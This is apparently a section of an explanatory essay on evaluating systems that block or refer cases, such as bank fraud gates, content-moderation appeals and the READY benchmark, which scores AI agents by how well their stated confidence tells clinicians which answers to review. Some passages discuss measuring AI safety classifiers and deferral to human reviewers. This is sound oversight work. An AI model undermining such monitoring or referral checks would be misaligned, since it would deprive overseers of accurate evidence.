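Planted cases don't measure how many of the real blocks were right. A bank, for example, rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. This is known as the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls it pervasive, especially where decisions screen people in or out, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

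Suppose a bank's gate blocks new customers who hide their internet address, and lets everyone else through. In one week it handles 10,000 payments:

| Payments | Number | Fraudulent | Outcome known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden address, new customer | 1,000 | 600 | No, blocked |
| Hidden address, established customer | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Visible address | 8,900 | 89 | Yes |

The gate stops 600 of the 691 frauds and wrongly blocks 400 customers. Its precision is 60% and its miss rate is 13%, but the bank can't calculate either figure, because it knows the outcomes of only the 9,000 payments it allowed. Those include the 91 frauds the gate missed.

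The next model will be worse if the bank trains it on these records. Among allowed payments, 2% of those with a hidden address were fraudulent, compared with 1% of the rest, so the new model will treat a hidden address as a minor warning sign. If it replaces the old model, most of the 600 frauds a week may go through. Manapat describes a similar case at Stripe, where a second model, trained a year after the first with the same method and the same kinds of input, performed much worse. He attributes most of the drop to the first model's blocks, though he says people tend to assume that fraudsters have changed their tactics.

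### Letting a few cases through at random

The bank can repair its records by allowing a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block. That is 50 payments a week, of which about 30 will turn out to be fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20, so the bank estimates that the 1,000 payments it would have blocked that week include 600 frauds and 400 legitimate payments. It also gives each allowed payment a weight of 20 when it trains the next model. One week's estimate is rough, since 30 frauds out of 50 is consistent with a precision from 46% to 72%, but a few months of data narrow that range considerably.

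If a missed fraud costs $100 and a wrong block $5, the test costs about $2,900 a week. A bank can learn more for the same cost by releasing payments at different rates. Manapat recommends releasing more of those just above the threshold, where the decision is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. A released payment that had a 20% chance of release then counts as five payments, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100. The bank can use the same records to see what would happen if it raised its threshold, without actually raising it. But a legitimate payment released with a one-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000 wrong blocks, so a single unusual case can distort the estimate.

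Random release is reasonable if the losses are small and the organisation running the test pays for them. In online card fraud the shop usually loses the money, so a payment company that releases suspicious payments to improve its own model should reimburse the shop. Random release is unacceptable if the harm can't be undone. For example, a test should not let through 5% of the commands that seem to delete a hospital's records.

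In those cases a company can run the blocked commands in an isolated copy, as Caper does, or have investigators look closely at a random sample of blocks. It can also use differences between reviewers, as the bail researchers did with strict and lenient judges.

Purely statistical corrections are weaker. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative data often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. In the bank's case, no payment from a new customer with a hidden address was allowed, so reweighting the allowed payments cannot show how those customers would have behaved. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes with verdicts on which experts consistently agree. That approach produced the best model in nearly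 all the simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), but if the experts shared a mistake, the model would learn it too.

The data alone can sometimes support a range of estimates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates by assuming that decisions depended only on recorded facts and that every type of case had some chance of getting through. Without these assumptions, it can give only ranges, and only for some measures of error. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) also uses ranges, and warns that evaluations are misleading if they ignore unrecorded facts that affected both the decision and the outcome.

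For example, if the bank's investigators are confident that between 30% and 90% of the blocked payments were fraudulent, the gate's miss rate is between 9% and 23%. That range is too wide for setting a threshold, but it shows that the gate misses a smaller share of fraud than a process known to miss 40%.

### Randomised comparison

A randomised comparison is the strongest test because it measures the harm that remains under each of two complete arrangements. The bank might assign half its customers to the gate and half to the current process, then compare fraud losses, wrongly refused payments and complaints. It should randomise by customer rather than by payment, because a customer whose payment fails will often try again, and the retry could fall in the other group.

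A bank could test directly whether its reviewers add anything to the score by comparing three groups: one in which the score decides alone, one in which reviewers decide alone, and one in which reviewers decide with the score. The trials in Colorado and Dane County could not show this because a person made every decision, with or without the score.

A trial that compares two gates must be very large when harm is rare. Suppose one gate lets through 17 harmful actions in a million and another lets through 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about nine million actions in each group. The groups can also affect each other. If thieves refused by one gate move on to customers in the other group, losses there rise, and the first gate looks better than it would if everyone had it. A month-long trial also can't show what happens once attackers have had a year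 to adapt.

### Measures that fit the role

Evaluating a system that blocks requires measuring its precision and miss rate at the threshold it will use, and counting false blocks separately for each group of customers. The number of blocks alone is little evidence of how well the system works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a refusal by auto mode, and it treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless commands has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so the same figure could arise even if no command were harmful.

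The best measure for an advisory score is the number of harmful cases found per analyst hour. Suppose an analyst checks ten alerts an hour and 1% of all alerts are harmful. If she takes them in order of arrival, she finds about one harmful case every ten hours. If she sorts them by score and 8% of those at the top are harmful, she finds about eight in the same time. The gain shrinks as she works down the queue and disappears if she has time to check everything, so the test should use the number of hours she has. She should also check a few low-scored alerts at random to learn what harmful cases the score leaves at the bottom.

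Evaluating a system that refers cases to people requires a *risk–coverage curve*. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a person, and risk is the share of those it gets wrong. As the system refers more cases, coverage falls. Risk should fall too, and it falls fastest when the score is good at identifying the cases the system would get wrong. If the score is useless for this, the curve is flat, and when half the cases are referred, the system still makes errors at the same rate on the other half.

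### Scoring the agent and its reviewers together

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, build this curve into a test called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Their example is a medical audit. An agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. The system accepts confident answers and refers the rest to a clinician. With coverage *c*, accuracy *a* on the accepted answers and reviewer accuracy *h* on the referred ones,

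reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

They tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate but needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers if nobody reviews | 27.2% | 27.5% |
| Wrong answers in the half it was most confident about | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Share referred under the policy that met a 76% reliability target | 39.2% | 29.6% |

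GPT-5.4 would need about a third more of the clinicians' time, because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

The procedure for choosing the threshold is useful well beyond medicine. A threshold chosen because it did well on certain cases will usually do worse on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases, froze it and tested it on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reached the target. GLM-5.2 failed with an estimated reliability of 76.2% because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, only 46% of policies passed when their thresholds had just met the target on the first half, but 95% passed when the researchers aimed five points higher.

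The weak point is *h*, because no clinician reviewed the referred cases and the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They calculated that Claude Sonnet 5's policy fails if reviewers get fewer than 68% of referred cases right, and GPT-5.6 Luna's fails below 89%. Reviewers receive the hard cases, as in the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, so a hospital should measure its clinicians' accuracy on the cases that its own threshold would refer.

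### Whether referring a case helps

Even an accurate system may gain nothing from its reviewers. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) estimate how much referral improves accuracy. If the model's answers are available for the referred cases, an evaluator can compare them with the reviewers' answers. The overall gain in accuracy equals the share of cases referred times the gain on those cases. If a system refers 10% of cases, an overall gain of one percentage point therefore means a gain of ten points on the referred cases.

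The study tested seven referral methods this way on five datasets. For hate speech, with 10% of posts referred, people were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the model on the posts they received. For galaxy photographs, people seemed to do better than the model when the system referred 10% of the images, but the difference wasn't statistically significant under the study's strict test. They did worse than the model once the system referred more than 30%. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Referring chest X-rays clearly improved accuracy for male patients, but the study detected no improvement for female patients.

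Sometimes the model gives no answer on the cases it refers, or its owner won't disclose one. An evaluator can then compare cases just on either side of the threshold, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose a bank refers payments that score 40 or more to reviewers. If the model correctly decides 88% of payments that score 39, and reviewers correctly decide 93% of those that score 40, review adds about five percentage points of accuracy at the threshold. This helps the bank decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it doesn't show how well reviewers do at a score of 70.

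The comparison fails if anything else changes at the same score. For example, the bank might also demand extra identification from 40 upwards, or thieves might have learned to keep their payments' scores at 39. Both ways of estimating the effect also require knowing the right answer for each case, so a bank that blocks payments still needs to release some at random.

### What appeals leave out

Appeals are the easiest evidence to collect, since the people affected bring the mistakes to the company. But as with YouTube's removals, the share of appeals that succeed depends partly on who appeals. Suppose two platforms each block 1,000 accounts, and both decide every appeal correctly:

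| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals from people wrongly blocked | 60 | 20 |
| Appeals from people rightly blocked | 60 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but the same share of its appeals succeed. It also receives a third as many appeals, perhaps because its form is hard to find, so a manager who counted appeals would think it was the better system. Appeals don't measure misses either, because nobody appeals when a thief's account stays open.

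A platform can correct for this by investigating a random sample of blocks, whether or not anyone appealed. If 30 out of 200 are wrong, the true share of wrong blocks is probably between 11% and 21%. The investigators need the same evidence that a successful appeal would have provided, such as a driver's trip records. They shouldn't see the score until they have reached a view.

### From informing to blocking

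A bank whose fraud score only informs its analysts could move in stages to letting the score block payments, starting with tests that can't hurt anyone.

| Stage | Go on to the next stage if |
|---|---|
| Replay on past payments | A frozen threshold costs less than the current process on newer payments |
| Silent running for two months | The number and kind of would-be blocks match the replay |
| Planted frauds | The lower end of the interval for the catch rate is above what analysts achieve |
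| Blocking for a random 10% of customers, with an appeal within the hour | Total losses, including customers' own, are lower than for the other 90% |
| Blocking for everyone, except for a small random release | This stage has no end, and the bank keeps measuring |

The first three stages should run while analysts still make the decisions. The last two can't be run in this form when the harm is irreversible, which is a good reason to keep a person or a strict written rule in charge of those decisions.

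The bank should write down in advance what would end automatic blocking. To limit mass failures like the Entra lockouts, the system should automatically stop blocking and alert the staff if blocks in an hour exceed, say, three times the highest hourly number seen in silent running. The bank should also check the randomly released payments that scored just above the threshold. With costs of $5 and $100, blocking is worthwhile only above a 4.8% chance of fraud, so if less than 4.8% of those payments turn out to be fraudulent, the bank should raise the threshold or return payments in that range to the analysts.

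Changes to the system should also send it back to an earlier stage. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by how much of the evidence they invalidate. If only the cost of a review changes, the bank can recalculate the threshold from its existing records. A new model or a new kind of customer requires new tests.

Switching a score from blocking back to advising isn't always safer. If the score starts to miss a new kind of theft, switching off blocking lets even more thefts through, and a temporary rule that holds all payments of that type would do more good. The switch also requires analysts who can still do the work, so a bank should keep enough of them after the score starts blocking and have them investigate the random sample of blocks to keep their skills current.
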